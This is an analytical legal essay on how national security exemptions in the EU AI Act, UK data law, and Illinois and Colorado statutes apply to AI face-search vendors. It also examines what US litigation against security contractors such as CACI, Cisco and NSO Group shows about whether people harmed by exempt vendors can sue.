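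Danes je nov dan asks the Slovenian government for a protocol that defines national security uses of AI narrowly and separates them from criminal investigation. It also wants a public register of all public-sector AI systems, including those used for national security. Governments will almost certainly refuse the register. The protocol is a more modest request, and it would also help vendors, who now have to guess whether a customer's purpose will still count as security when someone later checks.

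### Does the exemption free the maker of a general-purpose model?

Many AI products now depend on a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. The face-search company does not make one, because matching faces is a single task. But suppose it uses another firm's language model to let analysts search the gallery in ordinary language. If the company sells the tool exclusively for security, Article 2(3) exempts the tool. It is less clear whether the exemption also covers the firm that made the language model.

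On the wording alone, that firm is not exempt. In Osborne Clarke's copy, the purpose sentence of Article 2(3) excludes only "AI systems", whereas the exclusions for scientific research and for development before release cover "AI systems or AI models". Lawmakers presumably meant the difference, since all three exclusions are in the same article. It may have been an oversight, because the negotiators settled the rules on models late, but the EU did not correct it when it amended Article 2 in July 2026.

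The model maker's duties are also different in kind. It must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If it used more than 10^25 computing operations for training, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the maker must notify the Commission within two weeks. These duties begin when the firm puts the model on the market, whoever buys it. A firm that sells to banks and hospitals has the same duties if it also sells to an intelligence service, and meeting them does not require it to reveal how the service uses the model.

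A model made only for a defence ministry is the difficult case. Read literally, the Act would require the maker to publish a summary of training content that might include intercepted messages, and perhaps to tell the Commission that the model exists. The ministry would object, and its best argument is the competence sentence, which covers any entity that a member state has entrusted with security work. This would probably protect a firm that the ministry hired to train the model. The argument would be weaker for a firm that trained the model on its own initiative and then looked for military buyers.

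The literal reading also treats buying a model less favourably than building one. A ministry that trained the model itself and kept it would never place it on the market, so the duties for model makers would not apply. Governments wanted Article 2(3) to prevent this unequal treatment. An amendment adding "AI models" would remove it, but should keep the word "exclusively", because otherwise the maker of a widely sold model could claim the exemption by having one military customer.

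### What police vendors owe under the AI Act

The Act does not exempt policing. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote face identification for any customer and several tools specific to police work: polygraphs, software that judges the reliability of evidence, profiling in criminal investigations, and some predictions of who will offend or become a victim. A company that sells such a system to the police has a provider's duties. The regulator can demand the training, validation and testing data as well as the documentation. It can also see the source code if it needs to and other methods have failed. For police systems, each country must give this job to its data protection authority or to a body that meets the same conditions.

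Lawmakers did relax some rules for the police, mostly about publicity and speed:

- Providers and police forces register these systems in a secure part of the EU database that only the Commission and designated national authorities can read, and their entries contain less information.
- In an emergency that threatens public security or somebody's life, the police can start using a system before its compliance check is complete, provided they request authorisation without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.
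- Police reports to the regulator leave out sensitive operational data.
- When the law authorises a system for detecting or investigating crime, its provider need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

None of these exempts the company from testing its software or writing the documentation. Even the emergency procedure changes only the timing, because the regulator may authorise the system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Lydia Belkadi of the Belgian university KU Leuven told Biometric Update that the authorisation is limited and that the ordinary compliance check must follow.

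The strictness of that check depends on the product. Providers of most police tools certify their own work. A provider of face recognition may do so only if it has fully applied EU-wide technical standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, and the regulator takes that role when the customer is a police force. Journalists who investigated the negotiations criticised self-certification because companies might use it to avoid their obligations. Their criticism applies more strongly to a tool that profiles suspects than to the face-search company, which will need an outside assessment if the standards are late or it departs from them.

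The Act also restricts what the police may do with a match. If they search recorded footage for a suspect, they need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying someone on the basis of objective facts linked to the crime. They must record each search in the police file. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the match alone, so the wrongly matched man could challenge a detention that had no other grounds. EDRi's guest article argues that the distinction between live and recorded footage is arbitrary, because police could identify everyone at a protest from a recording. The Act prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, but if somebody broke a window at a protest, police would have at least a weak link to a crime.

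#### When the duties start

Nobody has to meet the high-risk duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists directly, including face identification and policing. Systems built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, have until 2 August 2028. According to the amending regulation, the delay is due to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

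The wait is longer for systems launched before December 2027, because the duties will apply to them only once the supplier significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore go on using an untested system until then, and a chain of shops could do so indefinitely if its supplier never significantly changed the design. This transitional rule could leave far more face-search systems untested for the rest of the decade than the security exemption, on which critics have concentrated.

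The 2026 amendments also changed who supervises some police vendors. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office now alone supervises that company's compliance. The exceptions include systems that law enforcement authorities provide, but apparently not systems that a company sells to them. The AI Office would supervise a company that built a police tool on its own language model, while the national regulator would supervise the police using it. When an investigation involves a public authority's data, the national regulator must assist the AI Office.

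### Police and intelligence services working together in Britain

Britain has no general AI statute, so a security vendor's legal position there depends largely on data protection law. The Data Protection Act 2018 has separate rules for ordinary organisations, the police and the intelligence services, with the loosest for the intelligence services. When MI5 and a police force worked on the same records, each had to apply its own rules.

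The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, lets a minister bring the police under the intelligence services' rules for joint work. The minister does this by issuing a notice that designates the processing, and may do so only if it is required to safeguard national security. Regulations specify which police and other law enforcement bodies can qualify, and the minister must consult the Information Commissioner before issuing a notice. A notice lasts up to five years, and anyone it directly affects can appeal to a tribunal. The Act also gave the police a broad national security exemption within their own rules, similar to the one other organisations already had.

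The British approach is the reverse of the European one. If an intelligence service in the EU lends its face-search tool to the police, the AI Act covers the police's use. In Britain, a notice can move the police's part of a joint operation from the stricter data rules to the looser ones, but someone must first decide in writing that the work is joint and concerns national security. Article 2(3) of the AI Act requires no such decision.

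The British notice designates processing by a public authority, so the company remains responsible for data it controls. If the company gathered its own training photographs, the general rules cover them, as the Upper Tribunal's reading of the GDPR in the *Clearview* case suggests. If its analysts search the joint gallery on the instructions of MI5 and the police, they are processing data for those two bodies, and the intelligence rules govern the search. A vendor thus gets the looser rules only for work it does on the state's behalf, which resembles the middle position. However, the notice need not describe what the company's software does, and nobody has to test the software before the minister issues the notice.

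### Exemption by contract in Illinois

Section 25(e) of Illinois's biometric privacy law exempts contractors, subcontractors and agents of a state agency or local government while they work for that body, whatever the purpose of the work. The exemption therefore covers a company that scans fingerprints for a park's time clock as well as one that searches faces for detectives. The law has no specific exemption for security work.

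Section 25(e) can protect contractors whose work is far from security, as the leading case shows. In *Enriquez v. Navy Pier* (2022), a worker sued the non-profit that runs Navy Pier, a Chicago tourist attraction, over its collection of biometric data. A public authority owns the pier and had hired the non-profit to operate it. The Illinois Appellate Court held that section 25(e) barred the claim. To rely on the section, a defendant must show that it was a contractor, that its customer was a unit of government, and that it was working for that customer when it collected or shared the data. The order is not binding precedent, though other courts may find it persuasive.

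The last of these conditions matters most to the face-search company. If Chicago's police send it a photograph of a suspect and it measures the face, it is working for the police at that moment and the law does not apply. But it measured the faces in its training collection before it had the contract, so if those included people in Illinois, it needed their written releases. The police contract does not cover the software's use in shops either. A later appeal decision supports this reading, holding that a government contract does not give a company blanket protection.

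A lawsuit against Clearview, the face-search company in the British case, might have tested this reasoning, because Clearview collected faces long before most of its customers asked for a search. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the company in an Illinois court in 2020, but the two sides settled in May 2022, before a final ruling on whether section 25(e) protected Clearview's police work. Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to Illinois state and local police, the customers for whom the exemption would have been most useful.

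Section 25(e) does not cover federal work, which also produces an odd result for a company that holds a federal intelligence service's face gallery in Illinois. Taken literally, the law would require the company to get a foreign agent's written release before scanning the agent's face. The company would presumably argue that federal law displaces the requirement, and after *Hencely* its case would be strong if the service had ordered the scan. Without such an order, it would have to comply like any other business. The company could avoid the problem by installing its software on the service's own machines and never holding the gallery itself.

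An exemption by contract is easy to apply, since a court can read the contract and check the date. But governments buy almost everything by contract, so the exemption protects the company at Navy Pier, where no security interest was at stake. It does not protect a vendor helping a federal agency find spies.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first broad state AI law in the United States, included a narrower contract exemption. The act regulated AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. It exempted work under, or in connection with, a contract with the federal Department of Commerce, the Department of Defense or NASA, unless the system helped to make decisions about employment or housing.

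A list of departments is a poor guide to where security work happens. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, belongs to the Department of Defense, so its suppliers would have qualified for the exemption. The CIA and the FBI are outside that department. A company that sold the same tool to the NSA and the CIA would have been exempt only for the NSA contract, while a company analysing weather data for the Department of Commerce would have been exempt for work with no security purpose.

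The law was due to take effect in February 2026, later delayed to June. On 9 May 2026 the legislature passed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (Szewczyk, 2026), by a lawyer at Ballard Spahr who expected the governor to sign the bill, describes the new law as narrower for most businesses but without the old exemptions for federally regulated organisations. He thinks it will therefore cover many organisations that had avoided state rules of this kind.

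The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no exemption for federal contracts or national security. But it regulates technology that materially influences decisions in seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Neither this list nor the old law's includes decisions about whom to watch, search or detain, so dropping the exemption will make little difference to security vendors such as the face-search company.

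The new law could still apply to a security vendor whose product is used for another purpose. Suppose a defence contractor in Colorado uses the face-search software to screen job applicants, and the results help decide who gets hired. If the vendor sold the software for that use, it must describe the training data and known limitations to the contractor, provide instructions for human review, and report significant updates. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, for a person to reconsider the decision. The attorney general enforces these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The 2024 law would also have imposed duties here, because its defence exemption did not cover hiring.

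The bill protects secrets without exempting anyone. A company need not make disclosures that federal law prohibits or that would compromise legally required programmes against fraud or terrorist financing. If the contractor's applicants were seeking secret work, the company could withhold classified details but would still have to provide the rest. This is close to the narrower alternative to Article 2(3), in which a vendor keeps its ordinary duties except where they conflict with a secrecy rule.

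Colorado also shows why counting exemptions is misleading. The EU AI Act covers face search by default and then exempts some of it, whereas Colorado's 2026 law doesn't cover most face search at all. Colorado's law therefore looks stricter on security vendors if judged only by its exemptions, but neither law would help the man whom the intelligence service detained.

### The three sales under each law

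The table lists the company's legal obligations for each sale, on the assumption that the company stores the face data and runs the searches itself. In the American rows, the intelligence service is federal and the police force is local.

| Law | Sale to the intelligence service | Sale to the police | Sale to the shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt if the company sells that version only for security; otherwise it must make the system comply | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027; by 2 August 2030 for systems already on sale | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027; for systems already on sale, only after a significant design change |
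| UK data protection law after the 2025 Act | General rules for the company's own photographs; intelligence rules for searches on the service's behalf | General rules for its own photographs; police rules for searches, or intelligence rules if a notice covers joint work | General rules |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | No exemption, but federal law may displace a duty that conflicts with the service's orders | Exempt while working for the police; earlier collection of faces not exempt | Full duties |
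| Colorado's 2024 law | Exempt if the customer is part of the Defense Department; detention not a covered decision in any case | No exemption, but detention not a covered decision | Covered only if the system helps with a listed decision, such as hiring |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No exemption, but detention not a covered decision | No exemption, but detention not a covered decision | Covered only if the system helps with a listed decision, such as hiring |

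## Whether people harmed by exempt vendors can still sue

An exemption from an AI law usually leaves the right to sue intact. Defenders of the exemption can argue that the public loses little, because a vendor that skips the regulator's tests still has to pay when its work injures someone. The best evidence on this comes from American suits against an interrogation company, a maker of network equipment and a spyware firm. None of the three relied on an exemption from an AI law, but no regulator of the kind the EU AI Act provides had checked their work beforehand, just as none would have checked an exempt vendor's.

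### The Abu Ghraib verdict

The Virginia company CACI Premier Technology supplied interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Between October and December 2003, its interrogators and American soldiers subjected detainees to sexual assault, dog attacks, threats and prolonged stress positions, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). The detainees who sued CACI in 2008 included the school principal Suhail Al Shimari, the fruit seller Asa'ad Zuba'e and the journalist Salah Al-Ejaili. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them, says in *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) that theirs is the only case by victims of torture after the September 11 attacks to have reached trial.

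The suit began with 20 claims. Some relied on state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as assault and negligence, and others on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear a foreigner's suit over a wrong that violates international law. After 16 years and five appeals, the jury had only two claims to decide, that CACI had conspired to commit torture and that it had conspired to commit cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The trial court had dismissed the claims that CACI was directly liable for these abuses or had aided and abetted them.

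A conspiracy claim depends on whether the interrogators agreed with the soldiers, so the men did not have to show that a CACI employee had personally assaulted them. In a July brief, CACI (2026) complained that in 18 years the plaintiffs had never used the court's evidence-gathering process to identify the soldiers who assaulted them. The first jury, in April 2024, could not agree on a verdict. In November 2024, a second jury found CACI liable and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million.

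On 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Judge Henry Floyd rejected several arguments that any security vendor would probably try:

- CACI said that it shared the government's immunity. Floyd answered that the company had never even argued that the government authorised the specific acts.
- CACI said that judges should not review military decisions. Floyd accepted that they may be unable to judge whether military conduct was reasonable, but held that they can judge whether it was lawful.
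- CACI said that the state secrets privilege should have stopped the case. Floyd found this an odd argument to make after a trial that had revealed no secrets, and saw no sign that the privilege had kept CACI from contesting the main allegations.

*Saleh*, the 2009 decision that had blocked state-law claims by other Abu Ghraib detainees, did not help CACI either, because the two surviving claims were federal. CACI had also sued the US government to cover any damages, but the court held that the government was immune. Had the verdict stood, CACI would have paid the whole sum for a conspiracy whose other members were soldiers. A contractor could fairly call that lopsided, but CACI was the only party to the abuse that an American court was willing to order to pay the three men damages.

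### Cisco and China's "Golden Shield"

The verdict's weak point was the Alien Tort Statute, which lets federal courts hear certain cases but doesn't specify who may sue for what. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court assumed that the Congress of 1789 had three wrongs in mind: piracy, infringing the rights of ambassadors, and violating safe conducts, which are official promises of safe passage. It added that judges might cautiously allow suits over modern wrongs that international law defines just as clearly. Al Shimari's case depended on that second part of *Sosa*, as did a case about surveillance technology that reached the Court in 2026.

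Those plaintiffs practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. In 2011 they sued Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of network equipment, and two of its executives. They said that the Chinese authorities turned to American companies because Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build the "Golden Shield", a nationwide system for tracking Falun Gong members online. By their account, Cisco sought the contract by promising to serve the crackdown. Its engineers in San Jose then designed software that identified individual believers from their internet activity, and later a video system that used face recognition to identify them at protests. They said that police arrested and tortured people the system had found, and threatened them using information it held about their relatives.

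Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products to help repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026). A trial might have settled whether the company built the system to order or sold standard equipment. But the trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, an appeals court revived it in 2023, and on 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to end the Alien Tort Statute claims before a trial was held.

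In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court was asked whether the Alien Tort Statute allows suits against those who aid and abet violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion went much further, holding that courts may not create any new claims under the statute. She gave two main reasons. First, suits over international law inherently touch foreign policy, since even a case against an American company requires a court to examine what a foreign government did. Second, the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress, particularly here, because the Constitution lets Congress "define and punish" offences against the law of nations. Under the Court's recent cases, judges should hold back if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might not want a remedy, and Barrett thought there would always be one in a suit of this kind. Congress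 had also passed its own remedy for torture in 1991, the Torture Victim Protection Act.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. She pointed out that the three historic claims do not appear in the statute's text either, so it is hard to see why judges may recognise those and no others. She cited advice from 1792 in which Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, and the attorney general both thought the statute covered the abduction of slaves from Spanish and French territory, which was not one of the three. As for foreign policy, the State Department and Congress had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, and China had not asked the Court to stop the case.

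Her reply on foreign policy is convincing for Cisco and even more so for CACI, which worked for the American government in a US-controlled prison. But it doesn't answer Barrett's other reason, which would apply even if every government supported the suit. The historical argument is harder for the majority to answer, because its only explanation for keeping the three old claims was that earlier cases had mentioned them and somebody might have relied on them.

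The plaintiffs also lost under the 1991 Act, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held that this does not cover people who merely help the torturer, and only Sotomayor disagreed on that point. In *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, Batt (2026) notes that the Act never applied to companies, so executives were the only possible defendants in the technology industry, and that they will almost always be at least one step removed from the torture.

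*The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) reports that 52 of about 300 suits under the Alien Tort Statute had succeeded by 2022. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. Barrett acknowledged in her opinion that many other suits had ended in large settlements, and the law firm White & Case expects those settlements to shrink (*U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, 2026). The man whom the intelligence service detained after a wrong match lost less from the Cisco ruling than the Falun Gong plaintiffs did, because the Court had already rejected a claim for arbitrary detention in *Sosa*, fearing that such a claim would cover any unauthorised arrest anywhere in the world.

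### The end of the Abu Ghraib case

CACI asked the Fourth Circuit to reconsider its March ruling in light of *Cisco*. The plaintiffs answered that the Supreme Court had left piracy untouched and that their claims corresponded to piracy. Like pirates, they said, CACI had committed cruel acts for profit, without any government's authority and in a place beyond any foreign government's control. Floyd had used the same comparison in March. CACI replied that being like a pirate is not enough, and that piracy happens on the high seas, not in "a military-run prison in the Iraqi desert".

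On 28 August 2026, the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Inc* (2026) and told the trial court to dismiss the suit. In an unsigned, eight-page opinion, the judges wrote that *Cisco* had "effectively overruled" the framework behind the March ruling, as quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). CACI owes the men nothing, although no court has found that the jury was wrong about what happened.

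Abu Ghraib does not quite meet the test for an accountability gap, because military courts convicted 11 soldiers and the army and Congress both investigated. But those proceedings dealt mainly with the state's role in the abuse. A jury judged the company under a law that has since disappeared.

### Prosecuting the guards instead

Criminal prosecution does not depend on a victim's right to sue, and in one case prosecutors charged a vendor's employees. On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a private security company protecting American diplomats, opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Iraqi investigators counted 17 civilian deaths, and American prosecutors later brought charges over 14 of them.

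The prosecution took more than a decade. In 2009 a judge threw out the first charges because prosecutors had used statements that the guards made under a promise of immunity, and an appeals court revived them in 2011. The guards also argued that the American law on crimes by contractors abroad did not cover them, because it applied to work supporting the Defense Department and Blackwater worked for the State Department. The courts rejected that argument, but a law that lists agencies can create this kind of loophole for vendors in criminal cases too. In 2014 a jury convicted one guard, Nicholas Slatten, of murder and three others of manslaughter. An appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten and resentencing for the other three, who received shorter sentences. Slatten was convicted of murder again and sentenced to life in prison.

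President Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020. Blackwater itself never faced charges over the shootings, and it settled civil suits by victims' families in 2010. Those suits relied partly on the Alien Tort Statute, so a family in the same position today would have less to bargain with.

Prosecution helps victims because the government pays for it and can compel evidence. But the government is also the vendor's customer, and it decides whether to charge the company's staff. A president can also undo the result, as happened here. Criminal law is also much better suited to a shooting than to a wrong face-search match. The engineers who trained the software on too narrow a set of faces were probably careless at worst, and few legislatures make that kind of carelessness a crime.

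### Why WhatsApp could win

Another company has had the clearest success against a security vendor. The Israeli firm NSO Group licenses the Pegasus spyware to governments. Pegasus can read a phone's messages, take screenshots and switch on the camera, and the target does not have to click on anything. In October 2019 the messaging service WhatsApp and its parent, now called Meta, sued NSO in California for sending malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones. CPJ (2026), an organisation that defends journalists, reports that the targets were in 20 countries and included many reporters.

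NSO first argued that American courts could not hear the suit because it had acted as the agent of foreign governments. The trial judge rejected this because a ruling against NSO would not enforce any rule against a foreign state. The appeal court instead relied on an American statute of 1976, under which a body counts as a foreign state only if it is part of one, such as a ministry or a government organ, or if a state owns most of it. NSO, a private company, did not meet this definition. Judge Danielle Forrest (2021) held in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* that a company outside the definition cannot claim a foreign state's immunity under any older doctrine. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal.

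NSO had also said that it only helped customers set up Pegasus and that they operated it, but the evidence showed that it was more involved. *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025) describes how NSO created WhatsApp accounts, used them to find weaknesses in the service, and placed calls that carried the code to a target's phone. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian laws against computer intrusion, as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, an announcement by WhatsApp's lawyers, Davis Polk.

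That October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, roughly nine times the compensation. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* quotes her explanation that courts had seen too few cases of unlawful surveillance "in the smartphone era" to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious. She also permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, but the ban does not cover NSO's government customers. According to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the ban and the damages. It filed a reply in August 2026, which MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) summarises, and the appeal still appears to be pending.

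WhatsApp had several advantages that a person under surveillance lacks. The code passed through its own servers in California, which gave it a claim under computer intrusion laws and gave a Californian court a reason to hear the case. It also had a contract with NSO, which had accepted its terms of service by opening accounts. Its losses were the cost of responding to the attack, so it did not have to prove which government had spied on whom, or why. Finally, it had security engineers who could detect the attack and enough money for six years of litigation.

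Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, had none of these. Between June 2020 and November 2021 somebody used Pegasus to infect their phones at least 226 times, according to a statement by their lawyers at the Knight Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. They sued NSO in the same federal court in 2022, asking the court to order the company to delete their data and name the customer. The first judge dismissed the case in March 2024 as "entirely foreign". An appeals court revived it, and on 30 September 2026 the trial court dismissed it again. Smalley (2026), in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*, reports that the journalists had not shown that California had jurisdiction, though they argued that the attacks ran through infrastructure there. They plan to appeal.

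Secrecy can also hurt wealthy plaintiffs. In 2026 WhatsApp told Hamilton that NSO was breaking the ban, and offered a Meta investigator's statement about 23 new accounts that showed signs of NSO's testing. It withheld how he had found them because it feared the details would help spyware makers avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes her view that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. Apple had dropped a similar suit in 2024 to avoid exposing security information.

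A website might sue the face-search company, much as WhatsApp sued NSO, if the company had breached the site's terms by copying photographs from it for training. The website would recover its own losses, but the man who was in the photographs, or whom the software confused with someone in them, would receive nothing.

### What state law can still do

*Hencely*, the Supreme Court's April 2026 decision on contractors in war zones, removed the broad bar on state-law claims that *Saleh* had imposed. Federal law had been the better route for a foreign detainee suing an American contractor, but since *Hencely* and *Cisco*, decided two months later, state law is the main one. The change came too late for the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs, who had only federal claims left. The Fourth Circuit's dismissal does not formally prevent a new suit, but the time limits for personal injury claims would probably defeat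 one about events in 2003.

The Falun Gong plaintiffs are trying this route. *Cisco* stopped judges from creating new rights to sue but left the Alien Tort Statute's grant of jurisdiction in place. The plaintiffs therefore argue that the federal court can still hear their case under the statute, and that state tort law gives them the right to sue that the statute does not.

State law claims can be difficult when the harm happens abroad, because courts often apply the law of the place of injury, which may be useless to the victim. In Iraq, for example, the American occupation authority made contractors immune from Iraqi legal process for work done under their contracts. But foreign law can also help. Batt points to a Florida jury that in 2024 found the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that killed the plaintiffs' relatives. She also suggests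 suing American companies in foreign courts, though those courts may lack jurisdiction over the company, and evidence of its role is harder to obtain from abroad.

If an American agency detained the man in the United States, most of these obstacles would not apply. He could bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim against the face-search company, subject to the contractor defences. But an exemption from an AI law would make that claim harder to win. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as strong evidence of negligence, and he could not use that argument if the statute exempted the company. The company might also have no test records for his lawyers to demand.

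Europe's new liability rules also give less help to people harmed by exempt vendors. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules. The AI Act's rules do not bind a vendor exempt under Article 2(3), so a person harmed by its software would lose the second presumption. The directive compensates people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for time spent in detention.

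### Treating the vendor as part of the state

Constitutional rights in the United States mostly bind the government and usually not private companies. In *AI Systems as State Actors*, a 2019 article in the Columbia Law Review, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued that courts should treat a vendor as a state actor, with the government's constitutional duties, when its system directly influences government decisions. They had noticed that when people challenged automated decisions about matters such as welfare benefits, agencies often said they could not explain a system they had bought, while the vendor had no constitutional duties.

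The proposal builds on tests that courts already use to decide when private conduct counts as the state's. One test is whether the company performs a traditional government function, another is whether the government compelled the conduct, and a third is whether the two acted jointly. The Supreme Court has applied this kind of reasoning to individuals, holding in 1988 that a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract was a state actor.

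A line of cases weighs against the proposal, holding that a government contract does not by itself make a company a state actor, even if public money pays for nearly all its work. Crawford and Schultz can answer that AI differs from a patrol car or a radio because it supplies part of the judgment that an official would otherwise exercise. That argument is persuasive when the face-search company's analysts tell the police whom to question, and arguably when officers treat the software's match as conclusive. It is much weaker when the company only supplies the software and the police choose which photos to search, set the match threshold and check each result.

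If a court accepted the argument that the company acted as part of the state, the man could sue the company over a police detention under the federal statute on rights violations by people acting with state authority. The company would then try to claim qualified immunity as well, and the court might find that hard to refuse given its ruling.

The proposal does least at the federal level, where security exemptions are widest, because the statute covers only people acting under state and local authority. Suits for damages against federal officers rest on a claim that judges created in 1971 and have since almost abandoned, and in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to private companies. *Cisco* rests on the same reasoning about the role of Congress. Treating an intelligence service's vendor as a state actor would therefore not give the man a right to damages unless Congress created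 one.

### When the evidence is secret

Any of these routes can fail if the government invokes the state secrets privilege. The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber testing secret equipment had crashed in Georgia, killing several people, including engineers from a contractor. The engineers' widows sued the government, which refused to hand over the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which the air force declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and contained nothing important about the equipment.

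Under *Reynolds*, the head of the responsible department must formally claim the state secrets privilege after personally considering the matter. A judge then decides whether disclosure carries a reasonable danger to national security. If it does, the court excludes the evidence, no matter how much the plaintiff needs it. Sometimes the case can continue without it, but the suit ends if the plaintiff can no longer prove the claim or the defendant can no longer present a valid defence.

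In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, five men sued Jeppesen over the planning of CIA rendition flights. The Ninth Circuit's majority was willing to assume that the men could make their case with public evidence and that Jeppesen could defend itself without secrets. It still ended the suit, by six votes to five, because the secret and public facts were so entangled that any trial would risk exposing the secrets. The dissenters wanted the trial judge to first go through the evidence, much of it already public, piece by piece. That would not have guaranteed a trial, but it would have required the government to justify each secret in turn.

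The privilege did not block the Abu Ghraib case because photographs and an army inquiry had already made the abuse public. A man wrongly matched by an intelligence service would have no such photographs. He may be unable to prove even that the service used the company's software, since the contract could itself be secret. In that case the privilege would protect the vendor as completely as immunity from suit. British courts can instead hear secret evidence in civil cases behind closed doors, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the excluded party's interests. The judge sees the evidence, although a claimant who loses may never learn why.

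Khaled El-Masri's case is similar to the face-search example. In December 2003 Macedonian border guards detained El-Masri, a German citizen whose name resembled that of a terrorism suspect. They handed him to the CIA, which flew him to a prison in Afghanistan and held him for months before leaving him on a road in Albania. He sued the agency's former director and the companies he said had operated the plane. In 2007 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the whole suit on state secrets grounds, and the companies have never had to answer his allegations in court. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights, which can hear cases only against states, ordered Macedonia to pay him €60,000.

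## Whether suppliers would leave without protection

Testing an AI system and answering lawsuits over it cost the vendor money, and a vendor that finds the cost too high can stop selling to the government. Supporters of wide exemptions say this would leave intelligence services with fewer and more expensive tools. Critics answer that vendors will make more mistakes if they pay nothing for them. Congress openly protected security vendors in 2002 and 2008, and both times it was worried about losing suppliers.

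### Costs a vendor can price

A company can estimate the cost of testing in advance and add it to its price. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Together, these are 5 to 9 per cent of the price. But a study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A large defence company could easily absorb that sum, but a start-up with one government customer might not be able to afford it.

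The risk of lawsuits is harder for insurers to price because they rely on past claims, and AI has produced few. The courts have not settled whether the developer or the customer is responsible for what a model does, as Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. It is also unclear which kind of insurance policy should pay. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, describes a September report in which the insurer AXA XL sets out four ways AI could cause a loss, including a defective output that harms a third party, but does not specify which policy would cover each. Several large American insurers asked state regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

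Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act frees vendors from testing duties, whose cost they can price, but leaves them exposed to lawsuits, a risk insurers struggle with. The argument that some risks are uninsurable therefore supports protecting vendors from lawsuits, but does little to justify exempting them from an AI law, except perhaps for small firms facing the set-up cost of compliance.

### Who pays for a fault

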